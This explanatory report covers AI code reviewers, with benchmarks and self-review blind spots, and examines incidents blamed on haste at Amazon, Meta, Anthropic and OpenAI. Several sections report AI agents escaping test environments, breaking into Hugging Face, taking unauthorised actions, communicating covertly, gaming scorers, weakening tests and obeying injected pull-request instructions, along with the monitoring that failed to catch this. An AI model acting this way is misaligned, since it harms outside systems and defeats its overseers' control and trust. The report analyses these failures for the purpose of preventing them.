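An AI reviewer is a language model inside a program that gathers material for it and passes on its findings. A review usually goes like this:

1. An engineer or agent opens a pull request, and the program sends the model the changed lines, the title and the description.
2. Instructions tell the model what to look for, such as logic errors or unhandled cases. Some tools also let it open other files and run tests.
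3. The model lists the problems it finds, with the file, the line and often a proposed fix.
4. Some tools then show the model its own list and ask what it missed.
5. The program posts the comments on the pull request or returns a verdict of pass or fail.

An automated review tool that only comments leaves the merge decision to a person, but one whose approval is enough to merge a change has replaced human approval.

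### What else a human reviewer does

In *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026) sorted review conversations from 300 open-source projects by the purpose of the first comment. More than 95% of AI reviewers' comments suggested improvements or pointed out faults. Human reviewers also made many comments like these, but 31% of their comments on human-written code and 17% on agents' code were attempts to understand the change. For example, one reviewer asked why the author was removing a dummy login used in tests. In another 4–6% of comments, they shared knowledge, for instance by pointing to an existing file the author could follow.

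A reviewer's questions can reveal that a change shouldn't be made at all. Suppose an AI agent misreads a request and writes code that gives cash refunds to customers who paid with a voucher. The code may have no bugs, so a reviewer looking only for bugs would miss the mistake, but a colleague who knows the shop's policy would object. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) argues that without a written specification, an AI reviewer can only check the code against itself, not against what anyone intended. Giving the AI reviewer the shop's policy would help, if the policy is written down.

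Human review spreads knowledge of the code and makes someone answerable for approving changes to it. When a reviewer approves a change without reading it or commenting, the approval only records their name.

### How many faults AI reviewers find

In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) tested nine AI review systems on 174 open-source pull requests that had each introduced a known bug. The best two found about a third of the bugs. Gemini Code Assist, the only commercial product in the test, found 8.1%, although AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A team that judged the tool by how useful its comments were would have greatly overestimated how many bugs it caught.

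A third is better than it sounds, because any human review before the projects merged these changes had failed to stop the bugs. The test therefore shows what an AI reviewer might add to human review, not which of them is better. The bugs and their fixes are public, so the models may have seen them in training, which would inflate the scores. On the other hand, the scores may understate what current tools can do. The strongest model tested was GPT-5.2, which newer models have since overtaken, and the systems could not run code, except possibly Gemini, whose workings are secret.

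*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* evaluated newer models that could open files and run tests. The models reviewed 90 fixes that coding agents had written for Django, a widely used web framework. All 90 had passed the usual tests, but the researchers classified 55 as wrong, mostly because they failed stricter tests.

| Reviewer and effort setting | Wrong fixes accepted (of 55) | Correct fixes rejected (of 35) | Average cost per review |
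|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 37 | 2 | $0.044 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 26 | 2 | $0.095 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 25 | 2 | $0.120 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, medium | 35 | 7 | $0.004 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 28 | 4 | $0.008 |

Even the best setting accepted 45% of the wrong fixes. These were hard cases, since ordinary tests had missed them, and some may not have been wrong. For 32 of the 55, the original request may not have required the behaviour that the stricter test checked. That judgement came from Claude Opus 5.5, which was also one of the reviewers in the experiment.

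Suppose one in six incoming changes is wrong, roughly the rate the researchers calculated for agents' Django fixes that pass the usual tests. Out of 1,000 changes, Opus at medium effort would reject about 88 wrong ones and accept the other 79. It would also reject about 48 correct ones, roughly a third of all its rejections. About 91% of the changes it accepted would be correct, up from 83% without a reviewer. The false alarm rate, meaning the share of correct changes it rejects, is uncertain because the sample had only 35 correct fixes. It could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%.

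AI reviews can be cursory too. At low effort, Opus answered without reasoning first in 18 of its 90 reviews. It approved all 18 changes, including six that were wrong. A company that chooses this setting to save time or money gets less thorough reviews, as it would from hurried engineers, but its records still show that every change was reviewed. Low effort saves only about eight cents per review compared with high effort.

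Neither test provides much evidence about security. In the first, 83% of the bugs were logic errors, and reviewers in the second were instructed to treat security remarks as feedback, not as grounds for rejecting a change.

### How often authors act on the comments

In the projects that Zhong and colleagues studied, developers adopted 16.6% of the code suggestions from AI reviewers and 56.5% of those from people. But AI reviewers made more than three times as many suggestions (88,011 against 25,673), so developers adopted about the same number from each, roughly 14,600 from AI reviewers and 14,500 from people. For every AI suggestion they adopted, they left about five unadopted.

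Developers can have good reasons for not adopting an AI suggestion. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unadopted suggestions that had received a reply. About 29% were incorrect and 16% were unnecessary. In another 24%, the developer fixed the problem a different way, so the suggestion may have helped even though it counts as unadopted.

Counting only suggestions about faults, code authors adopted about 5,500 from AI and 330 from people. This overstates the difference in what AI and human reviewers caught, because the count includes only comments with replacement code, and people usually described the problem in words. Still, AI reviewers clearly contributed many fixes. In the survey at a large software company, most users said AI had improved their own reviewing. These figures support using AI review alongside human review, but they don't show how many faults would get through without human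 reviewers.

### When the reviewer shares the author's blind spots

Suppose an agent's changes contain 100 faults, and a human reviewer and an AI reviewer each miss 30% of them. If they miss faults independently, about nine faults (30% of 30) get past both.

If the model that wrote the code also reviews it, it may fail to notice the same faults it failed to avoid when writing. Its review would then catch nothing, and all 30 faults that the human reviewer misses would remain in the code.

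| Faults the AI reviewer misses | Get past human and AI review | Get past AI review alone |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 30 |
| 65% | about 20 | 65 |
| 100% | 30 | 100 |

Every row assumes a careful human reviewer, and removing her more than triples the number of faults that get through. If she instead approves almost everything without reading it and misses 95% of faults, about 62 out of 100 get past both her and an AI reviewer that misses 65%, and removing her raises that number only to 65.

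Shared blind spots are hard to measure in public projects. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) explains that the records name the product that reviewed a change but rarely the underlying model, and don't list the code's actual faults. However, Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which an AI agent reviewed agent-written code, and in 94% of them the agent was reviewing its own code.

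*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of AI reviews. The test material was 30 items written by Claude Opus 4.6, a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, with 150 planted errors. Two separate reviews by Opus 4.6 together found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by another company's model together found 56.7%.

The two reviews by the author model also overlapped more. Of the errors that at least one review found, both found 52%, compared with 37–46% for reviews by different models. Together the two reviews found 42.7% of all the errors, which implies that each alone found about a third. Two independent reviews at that rate would have found about 54%, so the second review added much less than an independent one would have. Some overlap is inevitable, though, even between two human reviewers, because some errors are easier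 to spot than others.

The advantage of mixing models may also come from the reviewing models' ability, since the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest of the outside models. The study is a single-author preprint with incomplete records for the author model's reviews, and Song excluded one set of reviews after failing to confirm where it came from.

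*Broken by Default* (2026) measured how well models recognise security faults in their own code. The researchers took 89 pieces of AI-written code that a mathematical solver had proved vulnerable, and asked the model that wrote each one to review it for security. The models flagged 70 and missed 19 (21%), so they recognised most of the weaknesses they had failed to avoid when writing the code.

That is far better than the worst case in the table, in which the reviewer misses everything. But the models were told to look for security faults, which is easier than a general review. The detection rate also doesn't measure false alarms, since a model that flagged all code as vulnerable would have scored 100%.

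The evidence suggests that a model reviewing its own work has some, but not all, of the blind spots it had when writing it. Using a model from another company as the reviewer is a sensible precaution, though a weak outside model may do worse than a strong model reviewing its own work. In Song's experiment, the cheapest outside model did no better than the model that wrote the work.

### Forbidding human review, and requiring it

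StrongDM, a security infrastructure company, has an AI team whose rules forbid people to write or review code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, the company's technology chief explains the rules by saying that in late 2024, models became good enough for agents' work on long tasks to become more correct over time instead of accumulating errors (McCarthy, 2026).

The team soon found that ordinary tests were not enough, because agents would write code that passed a narrow test without solving the problem. So it wrote "scenarios", which describe what a user should be able to do from start to finish. It often keeps them outside the codebase so agents can't rewrite them to match their code. An AI model estimates how often the software would satisfy the user. The team also built working copies of services such as Slack and Jira, which let it run thousands of scenarios an hour and try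 out failures that would be dangerous on the real services.

StrongDM has therefore replaced reading the code mainly with testing what the code does. This is a serious check, and it can catch faults that a reader would miss. However, a page that shows customers each other's bank details will pass unless a scenario tries to open someone else's account. McCarthy gives no figures for faults or incidents, so we can't tell from his account whether the method is as safe as human review. He also mentions no output target and says the team's hands-off approach began with a hunch, so this is a deliberate experiment, not an example of engineers cutting corners to meet a quota.

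Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that this approach upends how we assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation isn't ready for it. A scenario can show that a refund works, but if a refund later goes wrong, there is no reviewer to ask why the code was approved.

Accountability is also central to the case for mandatory review made by OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security guidance. OWASP's *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* says that every AI-generated change needs a human owner and that AI approval is no substitute for human review. It gives several reasons:

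- Agents sometimes delete failing tests or weaken them, so tests by the agent that wrote the code give no independent assurance.
- Agents often edit files that have nothing to do with the task.
- An attacker can hide instructions in a pull request, and an AI reviewer with access to company secrets may follow them.

OWASP and StrongDM agree that a company can't rely on tests that an agent can change, but they disagree about whether the remedy is a human reviewer or better tests. OWASP also acknowledges that people can review poorly because they concentrate on the change they asked for and miss the agent's edits elsewhere. It calls this the most common failure in reviewing agents' work but gives no data to support that claim.

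Debian, a volunteer project that produces a free operating system, voted for a milder rule in August 2026. Under its *General Resolution* (2026), Debian expects contributors to understand, review and test AI output before submitting it, and holds them responsible for the result. The resolution doesn't require a second person to review their work. Voters rejected a ban on AI-assisted contributions. Supporters of the ban had argued that such contributions would exhaust reviewers and keep newcomers from learning.

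Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary* notes that the resolution adds no new check and relies on human review, which tends to shrink as the amount of code grows. OWASP's stricter rule has a similar weakness, since reviewers who are short of time can satisfy it by approving code without comment.

### When an AI reviewer can replace a person

For the earlier refund change, the expected loss from a fault is €1,000 and a two-hour human review costs €200. An AI reviewer that catches half of such faults cuts the expected loss to €500. If a careful human reviewer would catch 70% of the remaining faults, her review saves another €350, which is more than it costs. If the AI reviewer caught 90% of such faults, her review would save only €70, and the company could reasonably skip it.

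The tests so far don't support assuming that AI reviewers catch 90% of faults in general review. They also didn't have people review the same changes, so they can't show how AI reviewers compare with careful human ones. For now, the case for replacing human reviewers depends mostly on how much harm a missed fault would do and how quickly the company could undo it.

| Type of change | What a missed fault could do | Is AI review alone defensible? |
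|---|---|---|
| Wording on a help page | Confuse a few readers until someone corrects it | Yes |
| A small feature that engineers can switch off within minutes | Briefly inconvenience some customers | Usually, if the company monitors it closely |
| How the shop calculates refunds | Pay wrong amounts for months | Only with strong independent tests and a person who has confirmed the rules |
| Logins, permissions or customer records | Leak data that nobody can recover | No, on present evidence |
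| Tests, build scripts or the AI reviewer's own instructions | Let later faults through unseen | No |

The number of changed lines is a poor guide to risk. A single deleted line can remove the check that stops one customer from accessing another's account. Companies should sort changes by what they affect as well as by size.

Before a company stops requiring human approval for any group of changes, it can run the AI reviewer on the company's own past faults and count how many the reviewer catches. Pereira and colleagues recommend testing with known defects before deployment. The test should include faults that human reviewers caught as well as those they missed, along with correct changes so that the company can count false alarms. If the AI reviewer does as well as the human reviewers did, the company has good grounds to say that it has changed who looks for faults. A company that stops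 requiring human approval only because the queue is too long has dropped a check without knowing what the replacement catches.

Teams also need to replace the other functions of human review. The engineer who requested the refund change could explain it to a colleague, and the team could make someone responsible for it. Otherwise, the engineer on call when refunds fail may be the first person to read the code.

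## Incidents blamed on haste

After an outage or a break-in, investigators can often name the exact check that would have stopped it, which surveys and counts of reviews cannot do. Commentators have blamed several recent failures at technology companies on a rush to adopt AI. Four questions help to test that explanation:

- Did anyone document pressure for speed before the failure?
- Which check was missing, or failed?
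- Who says that the pressure led to the missing check, and on what evidence?
- What did the company change afterwards?

Many large technology companies have pushed their engineers to use AI, and all of them have outages, so the two will often coincide by chance.

### Amazon's cost tool in December 2025

The Financial Times described a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, in a February 2026 report, *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*. Four people familiar with the matter said that engineers had let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes, and that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment".

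Amazon rejects that explanation. It blames user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, and says the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. The interruption affected only the service that shows customers what they spend on AWS, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon says no customer contacted it about the interruption. According to The Decoder, a spokesperson called AI's involvement "a coincidence" and said Amazon had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

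Amazon and its critics disagree about what to blame, but both accounts suggest that the same checks were missing. An Amazon spokesperson said in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. So unless that default failed, someone either approved the deletion or had set the agent to act without asking. Amazon also says that a role (the set of permissions attached to a login) was wrong. It has since required peer review for access to production, the live systems that customers use, which suggests that one engineer could previously get such access alone. Tighter access would have prevented the deletion whether an agent or a person attempted it. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same error, but objects that an agent made this one.

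There is much less evidence of haste. The Financial Times reported that some employees had doubts about Amazon's push to roll out AI coding assistants. Gizmodo adds that Amazon reportedly advised staff to use Kiro over outside tools that many engineers preferred. Orosz argues that companies like Amazon reward the use of agents for as much work as possible, which "naturally leads to overuse". These accounts describe pressure to use AI tools, not to finish work sooner. None of them includes evidence that the engineers were short of time in December or gave the agent wide access to save time.

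Amazon wrote an internal report on the cause but never made it public, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*. That report might show whether anyone was in a hurry.

### Amazon's shop in March 2026

*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March, one of which left customers unable to check out for about six hours. The Financial Times obtained a briefing note that Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, had sent to engineers before a meeting about the outages. The note, which Orosz quotes, listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents" and mentioned "novel GenAI usage for which best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". In *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, the newspaper reported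 that, under a new rule in the note, junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Roytburg writes that the Financial Times saw two versions of the meeting document and that someone had removed the reference to AI before the meeting.

Amazon gives a very different account, saying that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, that none involved AI-written code and that AWS was not affected. In that one incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon still calls the cause "unrelated to AI", because its systems let a user's error do more damage than it should have. These statements are compatible if the bad advice led to the mistake and a missing limit let the damage spread as far as it did.

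Amazon also denies introducing new approval requirements for engineers who use AI, and it told Fortune (2026) that junior engineers do not need a senior colleague's sign-off for AI-assisted changes. But NDTV, citing internal documents obtained by Business Insider, reports that Amazon began a 90-day "code safety reset" that required engineers to get two reviews and document their changes before deploying them to 335 critical systems. Amazon may be able to deny the sign-off rule because the reset applied to all changes, whether or not engineers used AI. Treadwell could also have announced a rule that the company then dropped.

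Roytburg discusses the outages alongside job cuts. Amazon laid off about 14,000 corporate workers in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026, and its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company needed to be "lean" and "move fast". Having fewer people could leave less time for review, but Roytburg gives no figures for reviewers or their workload in the teams that run the shopping site. She also gives no evidence that the engineer who relied on the wiki advice was rushing, and the engineer may simply have believed it.

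Treadwell's remark about safeguards instead supports the claim that Amazon adopted the tools before it had settled how to use them safely. The company would then have been hasty, and the check would be missing because nobody had set it up, not because an engineer under pressure had dropped it. According to Roytburg, Treadwell planned to add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of the shop, so he at least thought that slowing some work down was part of the remedy.

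### Meta's disruption and a backlog of a million lines

Pressure on Meta's engineers is well documented, including the call to "think 5X" and the use of AI in performance reviews. DT Next's *The big bang*, which reprints a New York Times article, reports that Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told staff in a memo that "work that used to take months can now take days".

Very little is public about the failure at Meta. Futurism mentions in one sentence that Amazon and Meta both had disruptions after AI tools took unauthorised actions. It does not explain what happened at Meta, which check was missing or how Meta accounts for it. The memo makes haste a plausible explanation, but there is no evidence that it led to the disruption.

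The same New York Times article describes a financial services firm whose monthly code output rose tenfold, from 25,000 lines to 250,000, after it began using Cursor. This left a million lines waiting for review. The story comes from Joni Klippert, chief executive of StackHawk, a security start-up that works with the firm. She does not name the firm, so outsiders cannot verify the figures, and her company benefits when other companies worry about unreviewed code. Futurism repeats the story from the same article and does not independently confirm it.

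Her figures are at least consistent with each other. If reviewers kept reading 25,000 lines a month, the other 225,000 would go unreviewed, and the backlog would reach a million lines in about four and a half months.

A backlog doesn't necessarily mean anyone dropped a check. If the code waits until someone has read it, review is still working, and most of the tenfold gain hasn't reached customers yet. If the firm releases the code first and plans to review it later, it has dropped the check until the backlog clears. Klippert says the firm can't keep up with the code or with the rise in vulnerabilities, but she doesn't say whether it releases code before review. She attributes the problem to the volume of code and doesn't mention an output target.

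The article also reports that more engineers are downloading their employer's entire codebase to their laptops, because AI coding tools often work better there than in a company's secure online environment. A thief who stole the laptop could then get the code too. Joe Sullivan, an adviser to the investment firm Costanoa Ventures, called this "a crazy risk no one thought of six months ago". But engineers could download the code just for convenience, even without pressure from managers.

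### Anthropic's misconfigured tests

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were taking cybersecurity tests in an environment run by another organisation, which had mistakenly left it connected to the internet. Anthropic had turned off the models' cyber safeguards so that the tests would measure their full abilities.

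Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published a month later, attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and to faults in the models' behaviour. The models may have explained away evidence that the systems they reached were real, and they were willing to take harmful actions to solve a narrow task. Their test instructions also said that they had no internet access, which probably made matters worse.

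Anthropic relied largely on a single layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment. It had no process for verifying that the environment was sealed, no explicit limits in the instructions, and no monitoring that allowed it to intervene during a test. It mostly ran automated reviews on a sample of the records afterwards. Anthropic doesn't say that staff left these checks out to save time.

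It does mention speed when describing how it trains models. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives rewards for succeeding. Each task comes in an "environment", which includes the tools the model may use and the scoring rules. A badly built environment can reward cheating. For example, a model asked to write a program might get full marks for finding the answer in a hidden file.

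By spring 2026 Anthropic was producing training environments "faster than our systems could vet them". An automated system flagged suspicious ones, but a person had to decide each case, and new flaws began to appear faster than staff could fix them. In April the company froze changes to the environments for about a month. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of those in use and reinstated them only after fixing them. Reviewers also wrongly dismissed some of the automated warnings as false alarms, which kept flawed environments in training for longer. Anthropic doesn't say whether those reviewers were overloaded, used to false alarms or just mistaken.

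Anthropic suspects that flaws it failed to remove from its training environments contributed to the July incidents. To test this, it trained a model on 80 real environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. Neither the same model before this training nor several models Anthropic has released misbehaved to the same degree. So training on many flawed environments can produce this behaviour, but the experiment can't show that the flaws Anthropic missed were numerous enough to cause the July incidents.

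Of these cases, Anthropic's has the clearest link between speed and weaker checking. The company itself says that production sped up, vetting fell behind, and harm may have followed. But vetting fell behind because there was more to check, much as it did for reviewers at the company that doubled its engineers' output. Anthropic mentions no output target and doesn't describe anyone skipping a step to meet one.

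The company had also slowed some of its work before the incidents. In early April it decided that its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences, so it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its former work, and most had done so by early summer. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* presents the move as if Anthropic had just decided on it, which makes it look like a response to the July incidents.

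With the correct dates, the move is evidence against haste as a simple explanation, because more time for checking doesn't help if nobody thinks to look in the right place. A company that had put safety ahead of new products for several months still missed a basic check because its efforts were directed elsewhere. Anthropic says this work missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

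After the incidents, Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a system that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test environment and alerts a person, and it asked outside testers to verify before every test that the environment is sealed. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. It writes that setting the pace within a company means making decisions that "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". This describes its current policy and is not an admission that it had put speed first.

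### OpenAI and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, during cybersecurity tests at OpenAI, AI agents got out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the danger, according to its technical report:

- In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission.
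- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to a cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop the test.
- On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and took that service offline.
- On 7 July, OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests. Agents regained access to the internet the next day.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into Hugging Face.
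- On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives three kinds of cause, none of which is haste. The first is that the models cheated, persisted with tasks that may have been impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals. The second is that OpenAI had not extended the safeguards on its public products to all internal tests. The third is weaknesses in how OpenAI handled and passed on early warnings. The incentives that OpenAI discusses at length are the rewards that models received in training, not targets for engineers.

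Haste could explain why staff let a test continue after an alert and why OpenAI restarted testing two days after finding a serious compromise, but each decision has another possible explanation. Before the restart, OpenAI had removed exposed credentials and closed the weaknesses it knew about, so staff may have believed they had fixed the problem. The leaders who handled the July response also did not know about the message board or understand its importance, although an internal team had seen it in May. Poor communication between teams can lead to that mistake even when people have plenty of time.

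Another trade-off had more to do with usefulness than speed. In the technical report, OpenAI writes that its network controls "balanced security and utility" based on its understanding of the threat at the time. Some tests needed to download software, so the company allowed a limited route for downloads, which the agents found a way to misuse.

Monitoring was probably the most important missing check. OpenAI already had software that scans a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It covered much of the company's training and most of its internal use of coding agents, but not these tests. OpenAI says the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate is probably optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour with hindsight.

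*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers how the agents behaved, so it can't settle whether haste played a part. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI without payment. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and that 700 of those took part in the attack, mainly to learn how an automated scorer would judge their work.

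Wijk and colleagues' scope excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its plans to prevent a repeat, and the earlier incidents in training. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They had no remit to examine deadlines or management decisions, so the absence of haste from their findings isn't evidence that there was none.

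OpenAI is still reviewing the "process and operating practices" behind its response in the weeks before the break-in. The review may show whether there was pressure to keep tests running.

OpenAI paused some training of models intended for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It now requires monitoring of model reasoning in tests and training that involve tools and its more capable models. Staff who receive one of the most serious alerts should pause the work if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. That rule would have mattered on 27 June, when the decision to let the test continue seems to have depended on the judgement of whoever was on call. But slowing down after an accident doesn't prove that speed caused it, since a pause is sensible whatever went wrong.

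### Why incidents are weak evidence about haste

Incidents are failures by definition, and nobody writes a public report about a rushed change that worked. Suppose a company makes 9,000 changes under deadline pressure and 1,000 without it, and one change in 1,000 causes an outage in both groups. Nine of the ten outages then follow a hurried change, although hurrying made no difference. To find out whether haste adds risk, we would need to compare

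(outages after hurried changes / all hurried changes) with (outages after other changes / all other changes).

Incident reports count failures but not the total number of changes, so they can't be used to compare the failure rates of hurried and unhurried work. Often they don't even give the number of failures for each, because they rarely record whether anyone was hurrying. Honeycomb published both its number of incidents and its number of changes, so it could attribute most of the rise in incidents to the higher number of changes.

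The sample also omits failures that nobody noticed or disclosed, so companies that don't look for such incidents will seem safer than those that do. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) points out that OpenAI learned its agents had broken into Hugging Face only after the victim had reported an attack, a week after the event. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to begin the investigation that found its own three incidents.

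Hindsight makes warnings look clearer than they were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) is accurate about the missed signals, but the staff who saw the June alert didn't know what would follow. Suppose a team gets 200 similar alerts a year and 199 are harmless. Staff who let every test continue are right 99.5% of the time, and the public hears only about the other case. Whether the OpenAI staff were careless depends on how many false alarms they handled and how disruptive it was to stop a test, and OpenAI has not published either.

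Everyone who explains an incident also has interests. Amazon makes Kiro, so "user error" suits it better than a fault in the tool. GeekWire called Amazon's reply to the Financial Times "an unusually pointed public rebuttal". Engineers who would rather use another company's tool have a reason to blame Kiro. Orosz holds the engineer who failed to restrict the agent responsible, though he adds that agents can do damage in ways developers don't expect until it happens to them. An argument about whether to blame the person or the tool can easily leave out managers, who decide how much time people have and which tools they must use.

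Legal risk gives companies another reason for caution. Outside lawyers helped with OpenAI's response, and Alabama's attorney general has since subpoenaed the company, Axios reported. A subpoena could reveal internal messages about deadlines that a company would not choose to publish.

Even an honest incident report may not include enough detail to show whether haste was to blame. For example, "misconfigured access controls" describes what was wrong but not why nobody noticed. The engineer may have been short of time, not known the right setting, or followed a bad rule.

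Incident databases can then record disputed explanations as fact. The OECD, an international organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a database of AI incidents. Its entry on the March outages, OECD's *AI-Assisted Code Changes Cause Major Outages at Amazon* (2026), blames "inadequate review of AI-generated code" and says that AWS services failed too. Amazon denies both claims. The summary is labelled as AI-generated, and the OECD says the information does not represent its official views. A researcher counting such entries would still record an outage caused by poor review of AI code.

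A company could learn more from its incidents by comparing the changes that caused them with changes that did not. For each harmful change, it could pick four harmless ones from the same team and month, then look up whether each change was close to a deadline and whether it had the normal checks. Suppose 20 of 40 harmful changes were hurried, compared with 40 of 160 harmless ones. The odds that a change was hurried are 20 to 20 in the first group and 40 to 120 in the second, a ratio of three. Because incidents are rare, hurried changes were therefore about three times as likely to cause one. The company would still have to allow for the possibility that urgent changes, such as repairs to a system that is already failing, are riskier in themselves.

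### Answers to the four questions

| Case | Documented pressure for speed | Missing check | Who links the two, and on what evidence | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's cost tool, December 2025 | Pressure to use AI tools, but none shown to finish sooner | Proper limits on access, and probably a second person's approval | Orosz argues that incentives lead to overuse, without evidence about these engineers | Mandatory peer review for access to live systems |
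| Amazon's shop, March 2026 | A push for AI use, job cuts and a call to "move fast" | Settled safeguards for AI use, and a limit on the damage from one error | Roytburg sets the job cuts beside the outages; no evidence that the engineer was hurrying | New internal guidance and, reportedly, two reviews for critical systems; Amazon denies the sign-off rule |
| Meta, 2026 | Yes, including AI use in performance reviews | Not public | Nobody | Not public |
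| Financial firm with a review backlog | None reported, though output rose tenfold | Timely review; unclear whether unreviewed code went live | A security vendor's chief executive blames the volume of code and gives no records | Not public |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Training environments produced faster than the company could vet them; no output target mentioned | Verification that tests were sealed, live monitoring and full vetting of training environments | Anthropic suspects that flawed environments contributed, and a separate experiment shows that they could | Pauses in testing and training, automatic blocking and stricter rules for outside testers |
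| OpenAI, July 2026 | Not among the causes OpenAI gives | Monitoring of internal tests, and a reliable way to act on early warnings | Nobody; the outside investigators did not examine management decisions | Wider monitoring, a 30-minute rule for serious alerts and pauses in training |
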